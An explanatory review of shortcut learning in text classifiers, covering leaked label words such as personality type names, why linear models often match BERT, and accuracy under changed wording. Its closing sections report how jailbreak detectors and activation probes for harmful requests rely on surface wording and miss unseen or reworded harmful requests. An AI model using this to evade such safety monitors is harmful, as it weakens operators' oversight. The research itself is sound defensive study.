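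Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and two features that both predict the label perfectly. The simple feature puts the classes on opposite sides of a point, while the complex one puts one class in the middle and the other on both sides of it. After training, the weights on the simple feature are larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and those on the complex feature have hardly moved from their random starting values.

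Shah and colleagues also trained networks on data where a simple feature could predict the label with at most 95% accuracy, while each of several complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks scored 94% to 95% on test data, and shuffling the simple feature's values reduced this to about 50%. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was absent from training, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

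In a more realistic test, each image joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck. Replacing the vehicle half did not change the networks' answers. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, finds that networks trained on these pairs generally do learn features of the vehicle. A network may therefore contain information about the concept that does not show in its answers.

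### How predictive a feature is, and how easy it is to extract

In most datasets, a label word is both more accurate than the concept and easier to find, so a model's reliance on it doesn't show which property matters. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two separately. They use "predictivity" for a feature's accuracy and "availability" for how easily a model can extract it. Their core feature was right 90% of the time, while the shortcut's predictivity ranged from 50% to 90%. They varied the shortcut's availability by changing its size, up to dozens of times that of the core feature.

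In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, when two features were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the other feature, networks still relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. This over-reliance grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little of it, which is one reason they can do well on such data. This seems to conflict with Puli and colleagues' result, but Hermann and colleagues' data had no noise inputs that a linear model could use to memorise exceptions to the shortcut.

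In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) ran a comparable experiment on sequences and sentences. In the simplest version, a small network read ten numbers and had to detect a target property. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, which at first occurred only in sequences with the target property. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the training data with counterexamples that contained a 2 but lacked the property.

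They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values using a model that learns to predict them as they are sent. Easier features need fewer bits. Detecting whether a sequence contained a 1 took about 0.3 kilobits, roughly the same as detecting a 2, and the network stopped relying on the shortcut when counterexamples made up just 0.1% of the data. Detecting whether the first number equalled the last took about 398 kilobits, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large part of the data.

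Lovering and colleagues repeated the test with pretrained language models and 20 sets of artificial English sentences. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, and some of the shortcuts were single words, such as "often" at the start of every grammatical sentence. The easier the grammatical rule was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another transformer. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

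This fits the worked example, in which the 5% of texts with a wrong label word supplied half of the remaining training signal for the concept. Such exceptions help, but a model needs more of them when the concept is harder to extract.

More training data can also help. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on an unlimited supply of new examples, varying how complex a shortcut was and how often it agreed with the label. Simpler or more reliable shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature, but the networks eventually learned that feature even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time, though they also kept the shortcut in their internal representation.

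However, the core feature in that experiment was always right. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula that shows why this matters. They treat training as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost:

cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label

Here N is the number of training examples, and the extra bits measure how far the rule's predictions are from the best possible ones. A complex rule wins once N is large enough that its better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds. In tests on coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the order the formula predicts. If the label word is right 95% of the time and the concept 80%, the concept alone has both a longer description and worse predictions, so no amount of similar data would make it win.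 A rule that combines the two can eventually win, but in the worked example it gives the same answers as the label word.

### Would it help to model the whole text?

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, which means they learn the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns how probable each text is given a label, then chooses the label that makes the text most probable. It has to predict every word, so it can't stop learning once it has found one word that reveals the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) that this protects it from starvation.

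Li, Kumar and Pathak tested the idea on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with toxicity. The gradient from comments that fit the correlation soon vanished for the discriminative model, as the starvation account predicts, but not for the generative model. They then used the same architecture for both and compared worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and group a classifier handles worst. The generative classifier scored 61.4% and the discriminative one 35.7%. The generative classifier's overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8% against 91.4%.

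Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative*, reached the opposite conclusion about shortcuts. They first compared two small networks of nearly equal size, a discriminative one with 17,410 weights and a generative one with 18,440, on artificial data containing a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every training set size. Adding irrelevant inputs lowered the generative network's accuracy almost to chance but barely affected the discriminative network's.

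They then used SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. A language model rewrote the sentences in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English without changing the sentiment. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive sentences were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean, while the styles in the test set were random. Worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2, a language model that predicts one token at a time. Guessing would give 50%, so both classifiers relied heavily on style.

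On CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained ones. They included two "pseudo-generative" types, which learn to predict tokens of the text as well as the label but classify by predicting only the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
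| GPT-2, generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Masked model, pseudo-generative | 0.0% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

The two zeros are probably unrelated to shortcuts. Both models had an accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 score of 0.833. A classifier would get the same scores by labeling every comment "not toxic" if 88.6% of the comments were not toxic. At the other sizes, the generative model scored 5 to 16 points below BERT. But BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture and pretraining, so the artificial data provide the better-controlled comparison.

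The two teams also chose their final models differently, which may explain part of their disagreement on CivilComments. Li, Kumar and Pathak used an accuracy measure that weights both classes equally, while Kasa and colleagues used one that weights each class by its size. Equal weighting favours a model that predicts "toxic" more readily. Such a model would do better on toxic comments, where a classifier that always predicts "not toxic" scores zero, and worse overall, which is what Li, Kumar and Pathak found.

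In their artificial data, the generative classifier ignored the shortcut when the core feature was very consistent, but when they made that feature four times as variable, it did worse than logistic regression, whether or not the shortcut helped. Personality in forum posts is presumably closer to the variable case. Modelling the whole text therefore does not reliably reduce reliance on a shortcut. A label word is also part of the text, so a generative classifier learns that "INTJ" is common in posts by INTJs.

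### Why the same data can produce different shortcuts

The theorems about starvation and simplicity deal with two features in artificial data, while a forum post contains thousands of overlapping features. Simplicity also may not be the right explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, suggests that networks may learn whatever patterns are most frequent, and that frequent patterns merely tend to be simple. A label word is often both frequent and simple, so the fact that networks learn it doesn't show which explanation is right.

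It is also hard to predict from this account which shortcut a particular model will use. Two networks trained on the same texts, such as BERT and RoBERTa, can rely on different words, even though each word's predictivity is the same for both. Ease of extraction must then differ between them, because it depends on the model as well as the text. A tokeniser may keep "INTJ" whole or split it, and pretraining changes what a network can easily detect. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa came to favour grammatical features over surface ones only after a great deal of pretraining.

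The training algorithm also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised form of Muon, a newer algorithm. In the networks it analyses, which have no nonlinear steps, gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that training favours shortcuts when each step is computed from the whole dataset, and the core feature when each step uses a small random batch. Yet Shah and colleagues trained their networks with small batches and still found extreme reliance on the simplest feature.

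Minimum description length can measure how easily a model extracts a feature, separately from the model's final behaviour. But it requires training the same model to detect each candidate feature, so researchers can use it only for cues they already suspect, such as a type name.

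## Why can a linear model beat a more complex one on such data?

A classifier that relies on a label word only has to detect whether the word is present and predict accordingly, which a linear model can do as well as any network. A larger model can do no better than this rule, and it may have more trouble learning it.

### The best rule is already linear

Suppose a classifier has to separate posts by INTJs from posts by everyone else, and the only useful evidence in a post is whether it contains the token "INTJ". Let x be 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise. A fraction p of all posts are by INTJs, and the token appears in a fraction a of those posts and a fraction b of the others.

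By Bayes' rule, the odds that an INTJ wrote a post are the prior odds, p/(1 − p), times a likelihood ratio. That ratio is a/b if the token is present and (1 − a)/(1 − b) if it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and both cases fit into one formula:

log-odds = c + w × x

c = log[p / (1 − p)] + log[(1 − a) / (1 − b)]

w = log[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))]

This is a linear model with one feature. If the classes are equally common, a is 60% and b is 5%, then c is −0.86 and w is 3.35. The probability that the writer is an INTJ is 92% with the token and 30% without it. This result requires no assumption about the shape of the rule, because a yes-or-no feature has only two values and a straight line can pass through any two points. A more complex model using only this feature therefore could not improve on these two probabilities.

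With several tokens, the weights add up if the tokens are independent within each class. MIT's *Discriminative vs Generative Classification*, a set of lecture notes, derives this for naive Bayes:

log-odds = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w_d x_d

Each token's weight has the same form as before, with that token's own a and b. Suppose the jargon term "Te" appears in 30% of posts by INTJs and 10% of other posts. Its weight is then 1.35, and a post that contains both tokens has a 97% probability of being by an INTJ.

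Tokens in real text are seldom independent. If two tokens always occurred together, naive Bayes would count the same evidence twice and produce overconfident predictions. Logistic regression learns all the weights jointly, so it can split the weight of that evidence between the two tokens while remaining linear. A linear rule is less suitable when the effect of one word depends on another. "INTJ" is good evidence about the writer in "I am an INTJ" but much weaker evidence in "my husband is an INTJ", and a fixed weight for "husband" cannot properly capture that difference.

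The same argument applies to all 16 types. If people mention their own type more often than any other, a sensible rule is to count the type names and choose the most frequent one. A linear model can do this by giving each class a weight of 1 on its own name and 0 on the other 15.

### What extra capacity costs

A trained classifier can do worse than the best possible rule because its family of models does not include that rule (approximation error) or because there are too few training examples to find the best model in the family (estimation error). When the best rule is linear, a linear model has no approximation error, so a network's extra flexibility is no advantage. Training a network also means selecting from far more rules, many of which fit the training data equally well. The network can still do better if it needs fewer examples to find good weights, which pretraining sometimes makes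 possible.

Linear models also differ in how many examples they need. According to MIT's notes, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to the number of features, d, to get close to its best error. Under some further conditions, naive Bayes needs a number proportional only to log d. Doubling a vocabulary from 10,000 to 20,000 words would double the number for logistic regression but raise the number for naive Bayes by less than 8%.

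Despite this speed, naive Bayes usually has a higher final error because it assumes independence. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, concluded that naive Bayes often does better on small training sets and logistic regression on large ones. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, ran further experiments and simulations and doubted that this pattern is reliable.

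### One relevant word among thousands

In a bag of words, a label word is one useful column among thousands of irrelevant ones. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, worked out how many training examples different algorithms need in such a case. Most of the paper compares two versions of logistic regression. The L1 version penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to set many weights to zero. The L2 version penalises the sum of their squares, which shrinks all the weights but rarely to zero.

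Ng proved that with the L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. With the L2 penalty, it can grow in proportion to the number of features, even if a single feature determines the label.

The proof for L2 uses rotation. Each text is a point in a space with one axis per word. Rotating the points mixes their coordinates, so a new coordinate might combine a little of "INTJ", "weather" and every other word. An algorithm is rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test points together leaves its predictions unchanged. L2 logistic regression has this property because its penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is a squared length, and rotation does not change lengths. Such an algorithm has no built-in bias toward a rule that uses one word over a rule that mixes thousands. Ng showed that for every rotationally invariant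 algorithm, there is a problem with only one relevant feature that still requires a number of examples proportional to the total number of features.

In the first of Ng's experiments, each model had 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of which was relevant. The L1 version's error stayed low even with 1,000 features, while the L2 version's error rose quickly towards 50%, the error rate of random guessing. Ng repeated the comparison with three relevant features and with features whose relevance fell off exponentially, then ran all three set-ups again with 200 training examples. The L1 version performed much better with large numbers of features in every case.

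The limit in Ng's theorem applies to L2 logistic regression, linear support vector machines and neural networks trained from random starting weights. It does not apply to L1 logistic regression, naive Bayes or decision trees that split on one feature at a time, so the theorem does not favour linear models as a group. The logistic regression that Zainab and colleagues applied to the diplomatic cables had an L2 penalty, so the theorem cannot explain why it came close to the transformers. LightGBM builds decision trees, so the limit does not apply to it, and it was the best of five classifiers on the forum posts that still contained type names.

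Ng's limit is also a worst case, and irrelevant features do less harm in word counts than in the data from the experiments. Ng points out that a support vector machine's performance depends on the gap between the classes relative to the overall spread of the data. In the experiments, every irrelevant feature added random variation to every example, increasing the spread. A text has a zero for every word it does not contain, and TF-IDF software usually rescales each text's vector to the same length. Adding words to the vocabulary therefore does not by itself push the texts further apart.

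With noise-free labels, Ng's limit stops mattering once there are more examples than features. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, showed that noise makes the handicap last longer. They studied the prediction of a number that equals one feature plus random noise. If there are m times as many examples as features, a rotationally invariant algorithm has an average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of at least

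(d − 1)/d × σ² / (σ² + m)

where d is the number of features and σ² is the variance of the noise. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. If σ² is 1 and d is large, the lower limit is about 0.5 when there are as many examples as features, and still 0.09 when there are ten times as many. Warmuth and colleagues proved that simple algorithms without the invariance have a much smaller error.

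Their result applies to any network that has a fully connected input layer, starts from random weights whose distribution is the same in every direction, and is trained by gradient descent. A pretrained BERT does not start from random weights, so its difficulties with label words need another explanation.

### How a network can lose a word

The derivation assumes that the classifier can detect the token. A word count gives the token its own column, but a neural network may average it with other words, lose it when the text is truncated, or split it into pieces.

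Models commonly turn a long text into one list of numbers by representing each word as a list of numbers and averaging those lists. If the label word appears once in a 1,000-word text, it contributes one thousandth of the average. The other 999 words contribute the rest, and their contribution varies from text to text.

Suppose the numbers for ordinary words are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. In each of the 1,024 positions, the label word shifts the average by about 0.001, while the average varies by about 1/√1,000, or 0.032, between texts. A classifier that combined all 1,024 positions optimally would get a total shift of √1,024/1,000, which is also about 0.032. Texts with and without the label word would differ by about one standard deviation, so the best cutoff would be right only 69% of the time. A classifier using word counts would be right every time, because other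 words don't affect the label word's count.

With five mentions, the same calculation gives a difference of five standard deviations and an accuracy above 99%, so averaging mainly hides words that are rare in the text. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the numbers BERT assigns to words are not independent and its attention layers may spread information about the label word to its neighbours. A fine-tuned transformer can also learn to give one token most of the attention, and then there may be little dilution.

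Truncation can remove the label word from BERT's input entirely. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the average member of the personality forum dataset wrote 1,226 words, according to Choong and Varathan. Even if every word were a single token, only 42% of such a text would fit. A type name that occurred once, at a random position, would be cut off 58% of the time. With three mentions at random positions, all of them would be cut off about 20% of the time, and with five, about 7%. Cutting off the end of a court decision would not remove a court's name at the top.

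Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Modeling Approaches for Experience-Level Classification in Job Description*, found it plausible that dilution and truncation both affected BERT on LinkedIn job advertisements. The job title, often the clearest sign of seniority, was a small part of the input. The descriptions averaged 3,900 characters, of which BERT could process about 2,000, and in 29.9% of them the requirements came in the second half. When BERT processed the title, responsibilities, requirements and remaining text separately, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 82.6%. This change reduced both dilution and truncation, so the gain does not show how much each had lowered accuracy.

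Tokenisation can make label words harder to tell apart. Suppose a tokeniser splits each personality type into two halves, so that INTJ becomes IN and TJ. A post that mentions INTJ and ESFP then contains the same four pieces as a post that mentions ESTJ and INFP, but in a different order. A linear model that counts whole words can separate the two posts directly, while a network that reads the pieces has to learn which ones belong together.

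A transformer can in principle learn this easily because the pieces are next to each other. The results with character fragments on the forum also suggest that splitting may not matter much in practice. In Choong and Varathan's tests, logistic regression scored 73.2% with fragments and 69.7% with words and short word sequences. However, the fragments overlap, so they preserve more of each name than a tokeniser's pieces would.

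Fine-tuning adds a further risk because its result depends on choices such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the random starting values of the added classifier. The review *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022, since extended to May 2026) found that published accuracies for the same BERT model on the same data and split differed by up to 13 points. A two-point difference between BERT and a linear model could easily reverse if another team did the fine-tuning.

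For a given dataset and penalty, logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one best set of weights, and training it to convergence will find them. Training a linear model can still end too early, however. Zainab and colleagues got a warning that their support vector machine had not fully converged, and they treat its score as a conservative estimate.

### Sixteen counts against BERT

The most direct comparison between label words and a language model comes from the personality forum. In *Personality Prediction from Social Media Posts using Text Embedding and Statistical Features*, Majima and Markov (2022) tried to improve on BERT by adding other information about each person's writing. They ran each person's posts through BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, and averaged its outputs into one list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. A small neural network then used the embedding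 to choose one of the 16 types. They scored this choice separately on each letter pair and tested the system on a different tenth of the data in each of ten rounds.

The embeddings alone gave an average accuracy of 83.4%. Majima and Markov then added counts of words and word pairs, post topics, word and post lengths, and emoticon use. Each addition helped a little. The best combination, which used single-word counts, lengths and emoticons, reached 84.2%.

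They noticed in the data that people of every type mentioned their own type several times more often than any other, so they trained the same kind of small network using only the number of times each person had used each of the 16 type names. It reached 85.4%, better than their best system. The table also includes the majority baseline, calculated from the class sizes they report.

| Letter pair | Majority baseline | BERT embeddings | Best combined system | 16 name counts | Counts + BERT |
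|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion/extraversion | 77.0% | 83.1% | 84.6% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| Intuition/sensing | 86.2% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| Thinking/feeling | 54.1% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| Judging/perceiving | 60.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Average | 69.4% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.6% |

The counts did better than the combined system on all four pairs, though by only 0.3 points on thinking/feeling. On that pair, the 16 counts raised accuracy 31 points above the baseline, even though they contain no information about how a person writes.

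This result supports using simple features rather than strictly a linear model, because the classifier trained on the counts was a neural network. A linear classifier might have done as well, since choosing the most frequent name is a linear rule, but Majima and Markov did not test one on the counts.

BERT's score does not measure personality recognition either. Majima and Markov do not mention removing the type names from its input, so the embeddings probably contained traces of them. Averaging over all of a person's posts would have weakened those traces, which may be why the raw counts did better. BERT was also frozen, so training adjusted only the small network on top. A fine-tuned BERT might have learned to give the type names more weight.

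Adding single-word counts to BERT raised accuracy to only 84.0%. Those counts almost certainly included the type names, which are very common on this forum. The system therefore had all the information in the 16 counts and more, yet did worse. Ng's result would lead us to expect this when irrelevant columns surround a few useful ones, although the way the system compressed and mixed its inputs may also have weakened the effect of the names.

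Combining the 16 counts with BERT raised the average from 85.4% to 86.6%. The embeddings therefore contained useful information that the counts did not, which could be about personality or just other jargon from the forum. Majima and Markov note that the result is specific to this dataset and will not hold on others.

### Legal texts and the risk of a bad baseline

Linear models also do well on some data where nobody has shown that label words are responsible. *Linear Classifier* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) revisited six datasets from LexGLUE, a benchmark of legal texts. It trained linear support vector machines on TF-IDF values of single words, fine-tuned BERT as a practitioner might on a new dataset, and compared both with the BERT scores published with LexGLUE. The table shows micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all classes before calculating F1, so common classes count more.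 The linear scores are from a version that also adjusts the threshold for each class.

| Dataset | Linear model | BERT, run directly | BERT, LexGLUE's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A), human rights cases | 68.6 | 61.9 | 71.2 |
| ECtHR (B), human rights cases | 76.1 | 69.8 | 79.7 |
| SCOTUS, US Supreme Court opinions | 78.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| EUR-LEX, European Union laws | 74.7 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
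| LEDGAR, contract provisions | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.6 |
| UNFAIR-ToS, terms of service | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

When BERT was run directly, it scored more than six points below the linear model on both sets of human rights cases because the documents were truncated. LexGLUE had divided each document into as many as 64 segments of up to 128 tokens, run BERT on each segment, and combined the results with another transformer. When Lin and colleagues did the same, they reproduced LexGLUE's higher scores, which beat the linear model's. A researcher who compared only the first two columns would have drawn the wrong conclusion about BERT.

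Splitting the Supreme Court opinions into segments still left BERT more than ten points behind the linear model. A version of BERT pretrained on case law scored 76.6, so much of the gap seems to come from BERT's unfamiliarity with legal language. Lin and colleagues suggest that linear models do well on these datasets because the documents are long enough to make TF-IDF values informative, but they did not check for label words. If opinions about different areas of law simply use different vocabulary, the linear model's success on them is legitimate.

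Training time and hardware also matter when the scores are close. On ECtHR (A), the basic linear model trained in 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, while BERT took more than five hours on four graphics processors, including the search for good settings.

For text classification in general, Scherp and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned transformers are generally strong and recommend them when there is enough training data. But bag-of-words methods beat many newer and more elaborate systems. The review cites Galke and colleagues, who found that a simple neural network on a bag of words outperformed many methods that first build a graph of how words and documents are connected. Such a graph is built from the same texts, so it may not add any information. Like Majima and Markov's classifier, Galke and colleagues' network takes a simple input but is not linear.

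*Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a similar case from an earlier study, in which logistic regression on TF-IDF values beat several BERT-family models. It also warns that such linear models perform worse when training data are scarce or class sizes are very unequal.

### When a few words are enough, and when they are not

If linear models win because certain words reveal the label, their advantage should shrink on tasks where no small set of words does so. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compared a linear model with probes on four tasks. The linear model was logistic regression on TF-IDF values for 10,000 words and word pairs. The probes were small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a language model. Lee and Kondor trained them on one model and transferred them to two others, Qwen-3B and Mistral, without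 labels for the new models. The table shows AUC.

| Task | TF-IDF | Probe on Qwen-3B | Probe on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Content moderation | 0.874 | 0.836 | 0.820 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.966 | 0.972 |

Jailbreaking means trying to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. Attempts often reuse the same stock phrases, and every jailbreaking attempt in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words that best predicted the class. The linear model won easily on this task. It did fairly well on toxicity, where slurs and other distinctive words help, but was behind both probes. On sentiment it trailed by at least 13 points. Lee and Kondor attribute this to phrases such as "not bad", in which one word changes the effect of another, so adding up a separate weight for each word gives the wrong answer.

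The same pattern appeared with fewer labelled examples. With 25, the linear model had an average AUC of 0.842 on jailbreaking but 0.542 on sentiment, close to guessing. With 500, the averages were 0.967 and 0.710. A task that depends on a few distinctive words needs few examples, as the estimation-error argument suggests.

These comparisons do not include fine-tuned transformers, and a transferred probe may do worse than one trained on the new model's own activations. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish text, reports a macro-averaged score of 0.868 for logistic regression on counts of words and character fragments, and 0.911 for a fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish relative of BERT. It concludes that the task is largely lexical. Both scores come from validation data also used to tune the linear model's thresholds, so the linear score may be slightly too high.

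Classifiers that use word counts can do much worse than others when the label describes a more gradual or abstract property. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) grades texts by the state of mind they express. A classifier using TF-IDF values put 47.3% of the texts in the right tier, compared with 72.9% for one using the best sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that a transformer computes for a whole text). *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that a support vector machine using TF-IDF values did significantly worse than a probe. Its training examples were synthetic and its evaluation data came from other sources, so differences in wording may explain some of the gap.

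The job advertisements allow a test within a single dataset, because some seniority levels have label words and others mostly do not. Liang and colleagues sorted 80,717 advertisements into entry, mid, senior and executive levels, as supplied by the recruiters. Only 24% of the test advertisements contained an explicit keyword for a level. Logistic regression on TF-IDF values was right 73.4% of the time and BERT 78.4%. A keyword scan was right 50.4% of the time, not far above the majority baseline of 44.7%.

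The scan's F1 score varied greatly between job levels. Of the entry-level advertisements, 4.7% contained a keyword such as "junior" or "intern", and the scan scored 0.18 on them, compared with 0.78 for logistic regression and 0.83 for BERT. Of the executive advertisements, 70.9% contained a keyword such as "director" or "chief", and the scan scored 0.75, compared with 0.63 for logistic regression and 0.73 for BERT.

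Where most of the texts contained a label word, the simplest method, the scan, beat ordinary BERT, but the linear model on word counts came last. This is probably because the scan checked the job title first, while the linear model received a single count of each word across the title and description. "Director" in the title indicates an executive job, but in "you will report to the director" it does not, and the merged counts don't record where the word appeared. A linear model could have used this distinction if title words had been counted in separate columns. BERT with separate sections scored 0.79 on executive jobs, the best of the models that Liang and colleagues tested on the full test set.

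Words with several meanings explain some of the linear model's errors more convincingly than its insensitivity to word order does. "Lead" may describe a manager's duties or appear in "lead generation", a marketing task often given to beginners. Liang and colleagues blame word order, using examples such as "you will lead the team" and "the team will lead you", but their model also counted pairs of neighbouring words, so it captured some word order.

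### What to make of a linear win

When a linear model beats a network, the words in the texts, without most of their order, are enough to match or beat that particular network. The reason could be label leakage, as on the forum, or vocabulary that legitimately belongs to the topic. The network may also have been badly trained or unable to read the whole text, as in Lin and colleagues' direct run. Majima and Markov's result is more informative than an ordinary linear win because their counts included only label words. Those words alone were enough to beat the other systems, although the result does not show how much those systems relied on them.

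Comparing results from different papers gives even weaker evidence. Among the earlier judging/perceiving results that Choong and Varathan collected, a support vector machine scored 78.8% and BERT scored 67.2%. Neither of the teams that reported these results mentions removing the type names from the text, so one may have removed them while the other left them in, which could explain the whole difference.

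Majima and Markov's results add to the suspicion. They describe their basic system as similar to the one that scored 67.2%, since both put a small neural network on top of BERT embeddings, but theirs scored 78.0% on the same letter pair. The type names could explain the gap, as could other differences between the systems. If BERT scores 78.0%, the support vector machine's lead almost disappears.

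Leakage can also make the complex model look better. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars, a field in which researchers believed that complex models vastly outperformed logistic regression. They found errors in four papers, the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models, and none of the errors was visible from reading the papers alone. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

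The derivation at the start suggests why leakage can favour either kind of model. A linear model can predict the label from a single label word, but if the leaked information lies in a combination of features, a more flexible model can use it and a linear one may not. Even on the forum, where the leak consists of plain words, LightGBM gained more from the type names than logistic regression did. So a dataset where the complex model wins may contain just as much leakage as one where it loses.

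## What happens when the wording changes?

A classifier that relies on a label word needs new texts to contain that word too. If a share q of the texts contain it, the classifier's overall accuracy is

accuracy = q × (accuracy on texts with the word) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on texts without it)

Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of the texts that contain the label word and 65% of the texts that don't. If 80% of the texts contain the word, its overall accuracy is 92.2%. If only 10% do, its overall accuracy is 68.4%, even though its accuracy on each kind of text hasn't changed.

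The formula also shows that a test on familiar data can favour the classifier that does worse on new data. Suppose a second classifier relies less on the label word and is right on 90% of the texts with it and 80% of those without. It scores 88.0% on the familiar data, where q is 0.8, and 81.0% on the new data, where q is 0.1. The first classifier scores 4 points higher on the familiar data but almost 13 points lower on the new data. The two score the same when 62.5% of the texts contain the word.

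This calculation is optimistic because it keeps both accuracies fixed while q changes. Texts from a new source may also be harder to classify for other reasons, and some may contain the label word of the wrong class.

### When the label word misleads

A forum member may write "I am definitely not an INTJ". A moderator may quote a slur in order to condemn it, and a programmer may ask how to kill a process. If m is the share of texts in which a label word points to the wrong class, and q now counts only those in which it points to the right one, the example becomes

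accuracy = q × 99% + m × 1% + (1 − q − m) × 65%

The 1% figure assumes that the classifier follows a misleading word as often as a correct one. With q at 0.1 and m at 0.3, accuracy is 49.2%, slightly worse than guessing at random between two equally common classes. When a text's label word becomes misleading, the chance of a correct answer falls by 98 percentage points, almost three times the 34-point drop when the word is missing.

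*Baszta* tests its Polish safety classifier's separate hate-speech output on HateCheck-PL, a collection of cases that each target one linguistic pattern. On texts that quote or mention hate to oppose it, the output was right only 48% to 61% of the time. It did about as badly on neutral or positive mentions of a social group. However, it was right on 93% of the cases with profanity but no hate, so it was not simply reacting to rude words.

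Changes in spelling can hide a word that the classifier would otherwise recognise. The same classifier output missed 59% of hateful messages with extra spaces inserted.

### Probes for malicious requests

Companies that run language models want a way to detect malicious requests that takes little computation, such as a probe on the model's own activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, asked whether such probes detect harmfulness or only the wording of their training data. They trained support vector machines to separate harmful from harmless requests, using the activations at the last token of each request from language models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the range of accuracies across models and datasets.

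| Test texts | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unused examples from the training datasets | Either | Above 98% |
| Harmless requests from an unseen dataset, Dolly | Harmless | 79% to 95% |
| Harmful requests from two unseen datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench | Harmful | 0% to 43% |
| Harmful requests with the harmful content swapped for harmless content | Harmless | 8% to 37% |
| The swapped requests after paraphrasing | Harmless | 83% to 100% |
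| Harmless questions with alarming words, from XSTest | Harmless | 20% to 60% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is recall at a fixed threshold. A probe with 0% accuracy classified every request as harmless. Lowering the threshold would flag more harmful requests but would not always help much. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly requests and none of the harmful HarmBench ones, so it gave those Dolly requests higher scores than any HarmBench request.

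Wang and colleagues also tried naive Bayes on counts of single words, word pairs and triples. Its accuracy on the familiar data was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. Words and short phrases are therefore enough for a high score on these datasets, though the probes may have used different ones. Probes on the network's first layer, before most of its processing, were also 94% to 98% accurate on this data.

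The swapped requests test the influence of the sentence frame. GPT-4o, a language model, replaced the harmful content and kept the grammar and length, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests, so the frame could trigger them without the harmful content. Some replacements probably read oddly, because the instructions asked for harmless words that resembled the originals, such as "book" for "bomb".

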